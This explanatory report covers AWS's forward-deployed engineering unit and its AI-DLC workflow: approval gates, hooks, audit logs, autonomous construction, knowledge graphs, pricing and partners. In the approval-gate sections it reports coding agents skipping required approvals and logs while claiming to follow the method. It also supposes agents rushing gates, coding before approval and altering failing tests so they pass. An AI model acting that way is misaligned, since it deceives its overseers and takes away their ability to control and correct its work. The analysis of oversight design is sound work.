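*AI-DLC (AI-Driven Development Life Cycle)*, a copy of the version 1 rules, tells the model to wait for explicit approval at the end of nearly every stage and adds "DO NOT PROCEED until user confirms". The agent continues without approval only after the opening stage, in which it checks whether the project already contains code. Code generation requires two approvals, one for the plan and one for the finished code.

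While it designs and writes each unit, the agent must ask the person to either request changes or continue, and the rules forbid it from adding a third option. The rules don't include a reason, but an option such as "skip ahead to testing" would let someone waive several approvals with one reply.

The agent also keeps two files. A state file lists the stages it has completed or skipped, so that an interrupted project can resume. A log records everything the person types, verbatim and with the time. The agent must log each request for approval before making it and each answer afterwards, and it may add to the log but never overwrite it. In the invented insurance project, the log might show that the agent asked the claims manager to approve its plan at 10:02, and that the manager replied at 10:40 that leaks must always go to an adjuster.

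Teams can turn on additional rules, such as security rules. If the agent's work breaks one, the agent must fix the problem before asking for approval.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a check

All these rules are text that a language model reads. An instruction makes the model more likely to respond in a certain way but doesn't guarantee it, and other text, such as a request to hurry, can outweigh it. By contrast, ordinary code that moves to the next stage only when a stored field is set to "approved" will apply that check the same way every time, however simple the task looks.

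Agents have ignored the version 1 rules. Smets, an Amazon engineer who changed a copy of the rules in *feat(rules): enforce verbatim workflow via first-turn hard gate*, reported that agents had skipped the log, the state file and the separate approvals for each stage while still claiming to follow the method. Smets blamed wording that the model could "rationalize away when a task seemed simple". The new text lists seven actions the agent must complete before doing anything else, gives examples of violations and says that a small task is no excuse. Smets gave no figures on how often agents had skipped steps or whether the change helped. Firmer wording may make the failure rarer, but an agent can still ignore a written instruction.

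The log has the same weakness, because the model that might skip an approval also writes the log. A missing entry could mean that nobody approved the work or that the agent failed to record the approval.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so coding tools shorten the earlier parts of a long conversation. *WORKING WITH AIDLC*, a guide for users, warns that an agent that works through several gates in one session ends up with compressed or partly lost instructions. It recommends starting a fresh session at each gate and having the agent reread the project's files.

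### Version 2: code chooses the next step

In version 2 of AI-DLC Workflows, ordinary code maintains the saved state and audit trail, which the model maintains in version 1. *AI-DLC Workflows v2 Has Been Released as a Preview* (2026), from the Japanese technology company Classmethod, dates the preview to 18 June. The company listed version 1 as having neither saved state nor an audit trail, which is not quite right, because AWS showed both files in its version 1 walkthrough.

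Version 2 also takes away the model's choice of what to do next. As AWS describes it, the work runs in a loop:

1. The agent runs a program called the engine.
2. The engine reads the project's saved state and returns one instruction, such as to carry out a stage or to ask for approval.
3. The agent follows the instruction.
4. The agent runs the engine again.

When the instruction is a gate, the agent shows the person the options and waits. Another program records the person's decision, and only that program may change the saved state. The project can't advance to its next stage until a person approves the work or asks for a revision.

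The software also checks that somebody was there to approve. A small program records each time a person sends a message. If the agent tries to register an approval, the software rejects it unless someone has sent a message since the gate opened. Suppose the insurer's delivery agent finishes a design at six in the evening, after the claims manager has gone home. Under version 1, the agent might disregard its instructions and start coding. Under version 2, it can't mark the design as approved until someone replies.

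The program that records messages is a hook, meaning the coding tool runs it automatically at a set moment. AWS counts 11 hooks, although its table lists ten. Several run after the agent uses a tool. One of these adds an event to the log, so the record no longer depends on the model to write it. Another starts automatic checks for missing sections, incomplete coverage of earlier documents and common coding errors. According to Classmethod's *Tried running the newly GA'd AI-DLC Workflows v2.5.5 with Kiro CLI* (2026), the log could record 74 kinds of event by July, up from 67 in the preview.

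Reviewer agents can examine the work before a person does. AWS's *The blueprint*, which covers version 2.4, says a reviewer agent must try to refute the work and must support its objections with evidence such as a failed test. Classmethod described these reviews as advisory, so a person still makes the decision at the gate.

Version 2.4 has 32 stages and 14 agents. AWS counts only 11 agents on the same site's front page, leaving out two reviewers and an agent that selects the stages a project needs. The preview also had 32 stages, but it had 13 agents because it lacked the selecting agent. The 14 agents are mostly roles that the main model takes on. In most stages, it follows a file that describes a job, such as an architect's, and hands only heavy work, such as writing code, to a separate agent.

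The first three stages set up the project's files and have no approval gate. Each of the other 29 stages has one. However, a small project skips many of these gates, and an optional mode called autonomous construction removes others.

### What the code leaves to the model

The engine fixes the order of the stages, but a language model still does the work and presents it for approval. AWS's instructions for Kiro, which Classmethod quoted, recommend Claude Opus 4.8 and warn that with weaker models the agent may skip optional steps, including the review, or "rush approval gates". A customer that switches to a cheaper model may therefore get less careful supervision from the same software.

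Most hooks only observe. AWS says one hook in its table can change the course of the work, and that hook is meant to keep the agent from stopping partway. Another hook prevents a reviewer agent from reading files that belong to other units. AWS describes no hook that stops an agent from writing code while a gate is open. If an agent did this, the saved state would correctly show that the stage was awaiting approval, but the files would already have changed. The coding tool's own permission prompts may catch this, if the team leaves them on. In AWS's version 1 walkthrough, for example, Amazon Q asked the developers for permission before it created a folder.

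The customer also controls the settings, including one that turns off the check that a person has replied. AWS provides this setting for testing and says teams should never use it in real projects. An organisation that relies on the gates needs to control who can edit the settings file.

### Autonomous construction

Version 2 lets agents build much of a system without stopping for approval. Teams have to choose this mode, and several approvals come before it. During Inception, people approve the requirements, the units of work and the plan for building them, along with the overall design if the project needs one. According to AWS, construction then proceeds as follows:

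1. Agents build a "walking skeleton", a very thin version of the system that works from end to end. For the insurer, it might take one web claim, put it in a queue and show it to an adjuster. This first bolt always has a gate.
2. The software asks once whether people want a gate for every later bolt or want the agents to continue alone.
3. If people choose autonomy, the agents design and code the remaining units. Units that don't depend on one another can go ahead at the same time.
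4. The referee program merges a batch of finished work only if it is "green and untampered".
5. After the last bolt, agents run the full set of tests on all the units together. A person must approve the result before the project moves to the Operation phase.

"Green" commonly means that work has passed its automated tests. AWS does not define "untampered", but one obvious risk is that an agent could change a failing test to make it pass.

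The agents also can't add or drop stages or change the project's scope, because nobody is at a gate to approve the new plan. People can restore the gates by switching the mode back. Version 2.7.0, a later release from AWS Labs, limits how agents recover when the final build or tests fail, but the release notes don't give the limit.

The mode covers how the agents write the code and any decisions they make about each unit's business rules, security and performance requirements, and cloud services. In autonomous mode, the insurer's delivery agent could have added access to the payments database to its design and continued, with no security officer to refuse. A reviewer agent might have objected, but the tests would probably have passed, since the sorting system would still work with more access than it needed.

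The faulty repair to "BI" would have been even harder to catch. It passed every test the team had written, so the referee would have had no reason to hold it back. An engineer might have found it at the end, but by then they would have been reviewing the whole system instead of this one change. Autonomous construction therefore suits units whose requirements are clear and whose tests cover what matters. People have to judge whether a unit meets those conditions when they answer the question in step 2, using only the walking skeleton and the documents.

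### Why a review applies to one exact version

Agents can change a file within seconds, so work can change after it is checked and before it is used. Suppose a reviewer agent examines the design of the insurer's sorting unit at 2:00 and finds no problems. At 2:10 another agent rewrites the rule for doubtful claims. The claims manager opens the design at 2:15, sees that it has passed review and approves it, although the reviewer agent never checked the new rule.

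Version 2.7.0 prevents this by tying each review to one exact version of a file. AWS Labs does not explain why or how in its release notes. Software commonly does this with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The software can then compare fingerprints and treat the 2:00 review as out of date.

The change seems to concern reviewer agents in particular, because according to the notes, teams that have added their own reviewed stages need to specify which document the reviewer checks. The only mention of human approvals in the notes is that they now work more consistently across coding tools. It is unclear whether a person's approval also lapses when an agent edits the work afterwards. Such edits carry the same risk whether a person or an agent approved the work, and the risk grows when several agents work at once.

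### What an approval proves

When AWS released version 1, it warned that developers drift into letting AI decide everything. To counter this, it proposed that the people concerned meet at every stage to examine the agent's plan, and again to check the result. It also proposed that the software show the reasons behind each plan and record every approval.

AWS complained in the same post that many coding tools waste time on redundant approvals. AI-DLC tries to avoid this by leaving out stages that a project doesn't need, but a large project still has many gates. For example, a system with three units, each built in one bolt, would need 27 approvals to go through every stage of version 2.4 if each bolt had a single gate, or 39 if every design and coding stage within a bolt had its own. A 45-day engagement has about 32 working days, so this comes to about one approval per working day, though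 each may cover several long documents and some will arrive together.

Version 2 handles the record-keeping part of AWS's remedy well but does less to make people think. AWS recommends that a group review the work, but the gate it describes needs only one reply. AWS says that checking for a reply prevents both walking away and rubber-stamping (approving something without examining it). The check does prevent an agent from treating an absent person's silence as consent, but it can't prevent rubber-stamping, because a person can reply with approval without opening the document.

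In AWS's version 1 walkthrough, the developers read each document and then typed "Continue". The log would contain the same word even if they had read nothing. Version 2's log is more trustworthy because ordinary code writes it. A customer can use it to find out when someone approved a faulty design, but not whether that person understood the design.

Corrections are better evidence that people are reading what they approve. When the claims manager objected that a £300 leak might have ruined a floor, the log gained an entry that only someone who had read the plan and knew the business could have written. A pod could therefore count how often people ask for changes at its gates. A long run of approvals without corrections might mean that the agents are doing excellent work or that nobody is reading it. The pod could find out which by asking a colleague to review a few of the approved documents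 again.

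## What stays with the customer when the engineers leave?

AI-DLC's approval gates apply while a pod builds a system. Once the pod leaves, the customer has to run that system itself. According to Amazon, the customer keeps:

- the finished system, including its customer agents, running in the customer's own AWS account
- a knowledge graph, which holds the company's business terms, records and rules and the relations between them
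- runbooks, or written instructions for routine jobs and known failures
- architecture documents, which describe the system's parts and how they connect
- "trained internal champions", employees who are ready to operate the system without AWS

A runbook for the insurer's claims system might tell an engineer what to do if claims from the web form stop arriving. It will help most with failures the pod foresaw or encountered during its few weeks there. Someone has to update the runbooks and documents whenever the system changes, or they will gradually go out of date.

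Amazon emphasizes the knowledge graph most. In an ordinary software project, engineers take much of what they learn about the business with them when they leave. Amazon wants pods to record that knowledge in a graph that agents consult, so that it remains available after people leave.

### How the semantic layer works

Pods create the graph with a semantic layer, software that gives a company's scattered data shared definitions. Like the steering files that frontier teams write, it gives agents knowledge that employees usually pass on by word of mouth. The industry calls this knowledge business context, which Kelly (2026), in *Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents*, defined as the rules, definitions and operational knowledge that agents rely on to do their tasks.

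From Amazon's short description, the layer works roughly like this:

1. The pod installs the layer in the customer's AWS account and connects it to the company's data sources.
2. The layer adds descriptions to the data. For example, a column labelled "cst_cd" might gain the note "customer status: 1 means active, 2 means lapsed".
3. AI assembles these descriptions, and the relations between sources, into a knowledge graph.
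4. The layer publishes the graph in a governed and versioned form. "Governed" normally means that rules control who can read or change it, and "versioned" that earlier editions stay on record.
5. Agents consult the graph when they answer a question or carry out a task.

For the third step, AWS recommends on its database blog that companies start with the data they already have. A language model can read the structure of the databases and find connections that analysts would need weeks to catalogue. In a guide to building a semantic layer with Stardog, a knowledge-graph product, AWS describes a "virtual graph" that leaves the customer's records in their original databases and fetches them when an agent needs them.

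Suppose the insurer's sales department counts everyone who holds a policy as an active customer, for a total of 50,000. The billing department counts only those whose payments are up to date, for a total of 46,000. The finance director asks an agent how many active customers the company has, and the agent reads the sales database and answers 50,000. The next day, the head of collections asks for the same figure as part of a question about unpaid bills, and the agent reads the billing database and answers 46,000. The agent counted correctly both times, so neither executive has reason to question the number.

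A semantic layer can flag that the two departments use "active" differently, but it can't decide which meaning the company should use. The heads of sales and billing agree that an active customer is anyone who holds a policy, and they rename billing's group "paid-up customers". A data steward, an employee responsible for what a set of data means, approves both definitions. The graph now links "active customer" to the policy records, and both executives get a count of 50,000. If the insurer later decides to exclude people who have cancelled their next renewal, the count might fall to 49,000. The graph's earlier version would show that the drop came from the changed definition, not from a loss of 1,000 customers.

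Real companies have the same problem with more important numbers. Shimmin (2026) noted in *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* that sales and accounting departments define "Net Revenue" in entirely different ways, and that algorithms alone can't resolve such disputes.

### AWS Context

AWS sells a product, AWS Context, that does much of this work. It automatically maps the relationships in a company's data and lets agents search the resulting graph. *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* introduced the product in June 2026, the same month Amazon announced the engineering unit. AWS Context extends the graph behind Amazon Quick, an AI assistant for office workers, from one person's work to a whole organisation.

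The pods' semantic layer is closely related to AWS Context, though Amazon did not mention AWS Context when it described the layer. Brian Mitchell, the AWS director who spoke at the unit's launch, said AWS intended to put shared "semantic context" into "probably almost all of our engagements". Constellation Research, which reported the remark, expected AWS Context to play a big role in those engagements.

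*AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AWS Context became generally available only in December. Six organisations were already working with pods in June, so their pods must have used an early version or built the layer from other parts, as the Stardog guide shows is possible. Later pods have a good reason to use AWS Context, since it saves them from building a layer within a 45-day engagement.

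Two early users told Lagonsin's readers that AWS Context had made their agents more accurate. The Spanish bank BBVA tested it on loan processing, where a few specialists knew business rules spread across several systems. Agents answered 54% of questions correctly with only the raw data, 89% with AWS Context, and up to 97% after corrections. The manufacturer 3M reported that accuracy on its top questions about sales orders doubled, which means it was at most 50% before.

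These are large gains, but neither company gave the number of questions. BBVA also did not say whether the 97% came from new questions or from ones its staff had already corrected. Even at 89% accuracy, an agent gets about one answer in nine wrong, which is too many errors for a bank to let it approve loans alone.

The graph can also be out of date. Jake Dolezal, a data engineer at McKnight Consulting Group, said in TechTarget's *AWS latest to introduce context layer for agentic AI* that AWS had designed its June tools around stored data, while agents increasingly need live operational data. For example, an AI agent settling an insurance claim needs data showing whether the policy lapsed that morning. AWS has since previewed a way to catalogue live data from streaming services, but agents still need a reliable way to read it.

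### What the security measures protect against

Amazon lists three security measures for the pods' work and does not name the technology behind them.

Cloud customers often share physical machines. Hardware-based isolation uses a machine's chips as well as its software to keep one customer's programs out of another's memory. Some designs also keep out the cloud company's own staff.

End-to-end encryption scrambles data at its source and unscrambles it only at its destination, so anyone who intercepts it on the way can't read it. But the agent at the destination must be able to read the data, so encryption doesn't limit what the agent does with it.

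Amazon also promises that data never leaves the customer's governance framework, the customer's own rules about who may see the data and how they may use it. This guards against copies that the customer can't control, such as a file on an engineer's laptop or text in a supplier's training data. AWS's published guidance for a different graph system shows how it might keep the promise. That system communicates with AWS's services over private connections and uses language models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS says Bedrock does not pass customers' prompts to third parties or use them to train AWS models.

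The promise covers data but does not mention designs. AWS expects its principal engineers to produce designs that other pods can copy, so a customer whose business rules are trade secrets has reason to specify in its contract what AWS may reuse.

Most of this protects the data from outsiders, but an agent with legitimate access can also cause harm. AWS Context limits that access by giving an agent the same permissions as the person it acts for. If a claims handler can't open customers' bank details, neither can the handler's agent. Donald Farmer, founder of the consulting firm TreeHive Strategy, told TechTarget this was the best idea in AWS's announcement. This limit helps less when an agent acts for a senior manager who can see almost everything, so the pod and the customer still have to decide whose permissions each agent should use.

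### Who supervises the customer agents?

After the pod leaves, somebody has to approve changes to the knowledge graph, notice the agents' mistakes and stop an agent that is doing damage. Amazon's announcement of the unit does not say who should do these jobs.

AWS gives the most detail about changes to the graph. In AWS Context, data stewards review the relations the software inferred, add definitions and rules, and decide what to promote to production. Shimmin described a companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator, that shows experts where definitions conflict and requires them to settle each conflict before agents rely on either definition.

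Some changes happen without a steward. As agents use AWS Context, it records which sources give correct results and which join paths (ways to match records in one table with records in another) agents rely on. AWS says that when one agent finds a correct path, other agents can use it without a person revising the graph.

Farmer objected that this "assumes the agents are getting things right". A graph that learns from agents could spread their errors, possibly without anyone noticing. For example, an agent might match the insurer's sales and billing records by surname and address. This works for most customers, so other agents adopt it. But it treats a father and son who share both as one person, and counts the son's missed payments against the father. Because the matches look successful, the software probably wouldn't drop the method based on usage alone. BBVA's agents learned from corrections,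 which is one remedy, but somebody has to spot the error first.

AWS Context helps people investigate an error once they suspect it. It records what an agent accessed and under whose authority, and people can trace each answer to its source. Lagonsin gave AWS's example of an agent that assesses a water-damage claim and cites the exact policy clause it used, which a reviewer can check quickly. But the citation doesn't prove that the agent read the clause correctly, and someone has to look for errors. AWS sells monitoring tools, as Jassy told investors, but the customer must decide which results count as a warning and who responds.

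The customer should also be able to stop an agent, because the system runs in the customer's own account. The customer's administrators can shut the software down or withdraw the agent's permission to access data. This is technically easier than deciding who has the authority to do it at night, when the only person on duty may be a junior engineer who knows that stopping the agents will stop the company from processing claims.

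The insurer could settle this in a page of its runbook before its pod left. The claims manager would approve changes to the sorting rules, and a senior handler would check 50 sorted claims a week. The engineer on duty could stop the agents without asking anyone, and handlers would then sort claims by hand until the engineer found the fault. Sorting by hand works only if the insurer keeps enough people who remember how to do it.

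Someone should also monitor what the agents cost. Shimmin warned that agents can make thousands of requests in the time a person takes to open a dashboard, so a badly designed one could run up large charges before anyone checks its work.

### Self-sufficient, but on AWS

AWS promises that customers will be self-sufficient when a deployment ends. Part of that promise is that the customer's own engineers will be able to run the system, repair it and build another. They are supposed to learn this by moving from observing to operating during the engagement.

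Leaving a customer self-sufficient assumes that it has engineers to teach. In *"Self-Sufficient When We Leave" Has a Floor*, the newsletter writer shyanming pointed out that the six early customers AWS named, including the NFL and Southwest Airlines, all have engineering teams that could take over. A company with two overworked IT staff could receive the same documents and still need to call AWS when something broke. Even a customer with a strong team may keep its AWS pod for further uses, as AWS expects. The contract would look the same whether the first project went well or the customer could not manage without AWS's engineers.

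Self-sufficiency also depends on whether the customer could run the system without AWS. AWS argues that the customer owns what matters. The code and the graph sit in the customer's account, and AWS Context publishes its key metadata (descriptions of the data) in Apache Iceberg, an open format that many companies' software can read. AWS says customers can use these files to build other systems or migrate. Agents can query the graph through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to tools and data, so the customer can also choose a language model from another supplier. Shimmin recommended that buyers demand the open format from every vendor. Shimmin's firm, Futurum, discloses that it works or has worked for many technology companies, including those the article mentions.

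The export's description of the business is valuable, because rewriting thousands of definitions would be slow and costly, but the customer would still have to replace the software that uses it. An insurer that moved to another cloud would keep its approved definition of "active customer". But it would need new software to search the graph, apply each person's permissions, and run and monitor the agents, and would then have to test the whole system again. Its engineers would also have to relearn much of what the pod taught them about AWS's tools.

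AWS's pricing also gives customers a reason to stay. Creating and storing a graph is free for data in supported AWS services, such as the Aurora and Redshift databases, while links to the data catalogues of two outside suppliers, Snowflake and Databricks, are still in preview. Shimmin, who praised the open format, also thought AWS was positioning itself to own the "governance plane", the software that controls what agents may know and do. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, Hinchcliffe (2026) likewise argued that AWS wants to govern agents' work as well as supply the computing.

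A customer with capable engineers may therefore no longer need a particular AWS employee who understands its claims system, but it will probably depend more on AWS's software, because more of its daily decisions will run through it. A company that already keeps most of its data on AWS may reasonably accept this added dependence in return for a system that works. A company that wants to be able to switch suppliers could ask the pod, before it leaves, to export the graph and get one customer agent running on another supplier's cloud. The time that took would give the company a rough idea of how much work leaving AWS would involve.

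## How does this differ from consulting, and can partner firms do it?

Consulting firms have long sold the kind of help that pods provide, as have systems integrators, which connect software from several suppliers for a customer. Amazon says traditional consultants assess a company, recommend changes and treat each deployment as a separate project. It says its pods build the system themselves, charge for a business result instead of hours, and reuse what they learn.

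AWS's approach differs less from consulting than Amazon suggests. Many consultants also write software, including those in AWS's own Professional Services arm. According to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, the consulting firm Deloitte had a named FDE practice by December 2025, half a year before AWS. Consultants also reuse templates across clients. AWS differs more clearly in how it charges and whom it sends.

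### What a fixed price rewards

Constellation Research reported that AWS would charge fixed prices based on outcomes. A customer might pay an agreed sum for a finished system, whether or not it improves the customer's business, or some of the payment might depend on a result, such as faster claims processing. Amazon's announcement includes no prices and no definition of an outcome.

Either way, the supplier pays if the work takes longer than planned. Forrester regards this as a real change, because customers have usually carried the risk that a new system will not fit with their old ones.

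A fixed price also changes what the supplier gains by saving time. Suppose five engineers spend 32 working days on the insurer's claims system, or 160 engineer-days, and each engineer-day costs the supplier $2,000. They spend 40 of those engineer-days checking the agents' work. The supplier can charge $2,500 per engineer-day or a fixed $400,000. These figures are invented and ignore the cost of running the agents.

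| What happens | Profit if billed by the day | Profit at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| The work takes 160 days | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Better agents cut it to 120 days | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Engineers halve their checking, which cuts it to 140 days | $70,000 | $120,000 |

A supplier that bills by the day earns less when better agents speed up its work, which is a good reason to abandon daily billing. But with a fixed price, the supplier profits from reviewing less thoroughly as well as from building faster, and the customer may not be able to tell at release which one saved the time.

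Much depends on how the contract defines the outcome. If the insurer pays when claims reach a queue within ten minutes, the supplier could earn the full fee even if its system sends injury claims to the wrong queue. The insurer could instead hold back part of the fee for three months and pay it only if senior handlers find few errors in a random sample of claims. The supplier might then lose money for careless review, although three months may be too short for a rare and serious error to appear.

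AWS has another reason to be careful, because customers switch off systems they can't trust, and AWS would then lose the income from running them. That income also gives AWS less reason to design agents that use little computing, since a fixed project price does not limit the customer's monthly bill afterwards.

### "Fake FDEs"

R "Ray" Wang, chief executive of Constellation Research, complained at the time of AWS's launch that there were "so many fake FDEs". Suppliers had given the title to people who were really sales consultants, sales engineers or advisers. Wang said a real FDE solves the customer's problem and also knows "how to take the requirement and put it back into the product".

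AWS does well on the first half of this test, since its job adverts make FDEs responsible for a system from prototype to full deployment. The second half is harder to judge. Pods can report faults to the colleagues who maintain AWS's services, but those reports may not lead to changes in the product. AWS could answer Wang by naming features that began as a customer's request to a pod, but Amazon named none in its announcement.

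Bryant, the Omdia analyst, proposed a different test in Computer Weekly, asking whether the engineers understand why the customer is investing in AI and what effect it should have on the business. Someone who helped build an AWS database could pass Wang's test but fail Bryant's, for example by writing excellent code for the insurer without learning that a £300 leak can ruin a floor.

According to Constellation Research, Mitchell replied that the unit would have knowledge of customers' industries and that AWS was still working out the details. Mitchell also expected partner firms to supply some of that knowledge.

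This knowledge takes time to acquire. Forrester describes how Uber sent 30 of its engineers to sit with its finance, legal and human resources staff for two weeks at a time, because its chief technology officer thought that process diagrams and documentation were not enough to automate the work. One financial report that had taken two days then took ten minutes. Uber's engineers already knew the company, and a pod of outsiders that watched for two weeks would have only about a month left to build. Forrester expects companies to eventually employ such engineers themselves, and considers suppliers' FDEs a temporary aid.

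### How AWS brought in partner firms

At the launch on 30 June 2026, Vasquez told Channel Dive that pods had either only AWS engineers or both AWS and partner engineers. Vasquez expected most customers to want a mixed pod, since most already worked with a partner. Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi, which had all worked with the Innovation Center, had joined. Vasquez could imagine a partner leading an engagement but said, "I don't think we're fully there yet."

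AWS announced partner-led engagements within about four weeks. Pinapala wrote that AWS would help selected consulting partners build dedicated engineering teams, each using a reusable delivery harness. The announcement showed that AWS was ready to let partners lead, but gave no evidence that any had done so successfully.

AWS and its partners say they need each other. Rashid told CRN that partners bring existing relationships, industry knowledge and the staff to operate at scale. Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the AWS partner BizCloud Experts, said AWS was not a competitor because somebody would have to deploy the systems widely after the first project. Both have a commercial interest in the arrangement, but Bryant, who has less at stake, also called partners critical in the long term. Bryant said about two-thirds of technology spending goes through partners because customers prefer to buy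 that way.

On 6 October, Haranas reported that AWS had introduced credentials for partners' engineers, each at two levels. There are three subjects:

- Ground covers a company's data, systems and business context.
- Orchestrate covers agents, their tools and identities, and recovery from failures.
- Prove covers evaluation, monitoring, security, policy and "human control".

Engineers earn the credentials by doing practical work in an environment that AWS provides, and passing a multiple-choice exam is not enough. This is a reasonable guard against fake FDEs, although a prepared environment doesn't include staff, such as claims handlers, who follow unwritten rules.

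Partners have been adding engineers quickly. Jay Modh, chief executive of Intuitive.AI, told Haranas that the firm had deployed about 42 FDEs in one month, enough for seven or eight pods. *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Caylent had 125 FDEs and that its chief executive, Val Henderson, expected a third of the company to fit the role within a year. Henderson acknowledged that it is easy to "slap an FDE title" on existing staff, but said Caylent looks for people who combine engineering skill, fluency with AI and an understanding of customers.

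Forrester thinks only the largest integrators can supply thousands of engineers, but isn't sure they can do so without going back to ordinary consulting projects. AWS has the same worry. Borno told Haranas that the training was meant to stop partners from following "the same old business model".

### What a partner must prove

AWS announced its FDE Competency, a badge for whole firms, at its re:Invent conference. According to Haranas, a firm must:

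- belong to the Advanced or Premier tier of AWS's partner network
- already hold AWS's AI Competency and Data Competency
- have a dedicated FDE practice with engineers who hold AWS credentials
- show that it has completed engagements for AWS customers
- have a repeatable way of working, including its own delivery harness

Julia Chen of AWS said the harness should contain tests for agents, tools for operating them, connections to data, and "domain ontologies", which are formal descriptions of the things in an industry and how they relate. AWS also expects partners to build agents that help the partners do their own work, for example by proposing designs.

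Chen said the partner "can own permanently" the harness that each engagement produces. That makes later projects faster, but customers may not want everything in the harness reused. Reusing an ontology that records that claims belong to policies is harmless, since any insurer could write one. But an insurer would not want its partner to bring the insurer's rules for spotting doubtful claims to a rival's project, so the contract needs to separate the two.

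AWS says little in public about human review. Chen said firms have to meet a standard for "process and governance", and AWS says partner engagements meet the same standard as its own. The requirements Haranas reported don't set a minimum number of approval gates, limit how many agents one engineer may supervise or specify which outputs a person must read. AWS may set such rules in its detailed criteria. The Prove credential is the closest thing to a test of supervision, but it is unclear whether every partner-led pod must include someone who holds it.

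Haranas also reported that an automated review process, probably the one AWS uses to assess firms' applications, cuts processing time by 70%. If so, software helps decide which firms are fit to supervise agents. Applicants also face a separate, earlier check. Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, said in CRN's *AWS Launches ‘Important’ Agentic AI Competency To Elevate Partners* that the AI Competency involves a rigorous third-party review of evidence.

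The limited public detail matters because a partner depends more than AWS does on profit from the project itself, so it may have more reason to save time on review. The FDE requirements Haranas listed do not include fixed pricing, but any partner that charges a fixed price will face the incentives in the table above.

AWS's financial incentives for partners can conflict. In June, AWS (2026) introduced funding that depends on customers showing they have benefited from a service. *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that from 2027, AWS will also base partner incentives on how much AWS revenue each firm brings in. Under that measure, a partner could earn more if its agents read each claim three times instead of once.

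Bushman of World Wide Technology, which plans to apply for the competency, said it also gives partners access to funding and to customers that AWS refers.

### AWS, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

AWS's main rivals organise similar work differently. According to Forrester, OpenAI uses a separate company, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and mostly owns. CX Today's *Forget the Model Wars. Vendors Are Now Competing on Enterprise AI Deployment* reports that the company has more than $4 billion in initial funding and 19 partner firms, led by the investment firm TPG. OpenAI staffed it by buying an engineering firm, which supplied about 150 people, according to the technology services company Tavant (2026).

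Anthropic's venture, launched on 15 July as Ode with Anthropic, is aimed at medium-sized companies. Google Cloud has promised to hire its own FDEs and is spending $750 million on a partner programme that includes them. The table shows AWS as of December 2026 and the other three as of July.

| Supplier | Who employs the engineers | Who funds them | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS, with partners' staff in some pods | Amazon, $1 billion | Several suppliers' models, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Amazon's |
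| OpenAI Deployment Company | A separate company that OpenAI controls | OpenAI and outside investors, over $4 billion | OpenAI's |
| Ode with Anthropic | A separate services company | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, $1.5 billion | Mainly Claude |
| Google Cloud | Google, alongside partners | Google, $750 million for the wider partner programme | Probably Gemini, after which Google named the programme |

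The sums are not comparable, since some of them also pay for acquisitions, training or partners' work.

AWS offers the widest choice of models. Bushman described customers choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI on Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had added its own Ergo model in December. An AWS engineer therefore has less reason than an OpenAI engineer to favour a particular company's model, but more reason to keep the system on AWS.

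OpenAI has a sharper conflict with its partners. Tavant, which sells engineering services itself, pointed out that OpenAI certifies McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to deliver its systems while its own deployment company competes with them for customers. McKinsey and Capgemini have also invested in that company, so they may profit from work they lose to it. AWS's partners have no stake in its engineering unit, and they rely on AWS to refer customers whom its own pods could serve.

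## What have the Allen Institute and other early customers received?

Amazon has not said what its engineers built for the Allen Institute, a non-profit biology research centre in Seattle, and the institute does not seem to have described the project either. Amazon named the institute as one of six customers at the unit's launch, and Brian Mitchell of AWS said that forward-deployed engineers had worked on a project there, according to Constellation Research.

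The Brain Knowledge Platform, a public database of brain cells, is separate from that project. Neuroscience laboratories use their own names and categories for cells, which makes their findings hard to combine. According to the Allen Institute, the platform organises these descriptions into one searchable map. A pod's semantic layer does a similar job, but no public source connects the platform with the unit. Columbia University's *Funding Forward*, a notice for a February 2026 event, says that the institute developed the platform from data on more than 34 million cells, with cloud and AI infrastructure support from AWS. GeekWire's *Allen Institute taps AWS, Google to spur ‘aha moments’ in neuroscience* (2025) appeared seven months before the unit's launch and also credits Google.

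The institute also has a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AWS sells. Anthropic (2026) announced it in February, along with a similar partnership with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Kim (2026) wrote that autonomous agents would speed up the institute's research "from months to hours", which sounds much like AWS's promise for its pods. Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic wants agents to help with the unglamorous work between discoveries. AWS has published a case study of a third project, in which the institute uses a research computing platform from the partner firm Code Ocean.

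### NFL Fantasy AI

The NFL is the best-documented of the six customers. Its chief information officer, Gary Brantley, said in Amazon's announcement that AWS's FDEs had worked alongside the league's staff and put products into production "in just weeks". He named two, NFL Fantasy AI and NFL IQ.

In fantasy football, fans pick a team of athletes and score points for what those athletes do in real games. NFL Fantasy AI advises subscribers on decisions such as which quarterback to play on Sunday. The NFL credited the Innovation Center in its launch notice, about ten months before AWS announced the unit. Brantley may have counted the centre's staff as FDEs, since AWS does much the same. Taimur Rashid told CRN that AWS had been doing this kind of work through the centre for three years.

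Kazuya's *NFL Fantasy AI* contains a machine-made transcript of a talk about the project from AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2025. The speakers were Michael Butler and Henry Wang of the Innovation Center and Mike Band, who manages research and analytics for the league's player-tracking data. Band said the centre's staff approached the league in June 2025, when the league had an idea but no design or requirements. The product reached fans eight weeks later. That was 11 days longer than a pod's standard engagement and at the top of the six-to-eight-week range that Kell reported for the centre's early projects.

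The team benefited from AWS's years of work with the league and from the league's existing structured database of statistics. Working out what the statistics meant was harder. A "snap" is the start of a play, but a figure for a player's snaps might be a count or a share of the team's total. The league's analysts explained how they would break down a fan's question and which statistics they would use. From this, the team quickly built a short dictionary, a small version of a semantic layer. They gave the agent only the entries relevant to each question, which cut the amount of text it first had to read by 70%.

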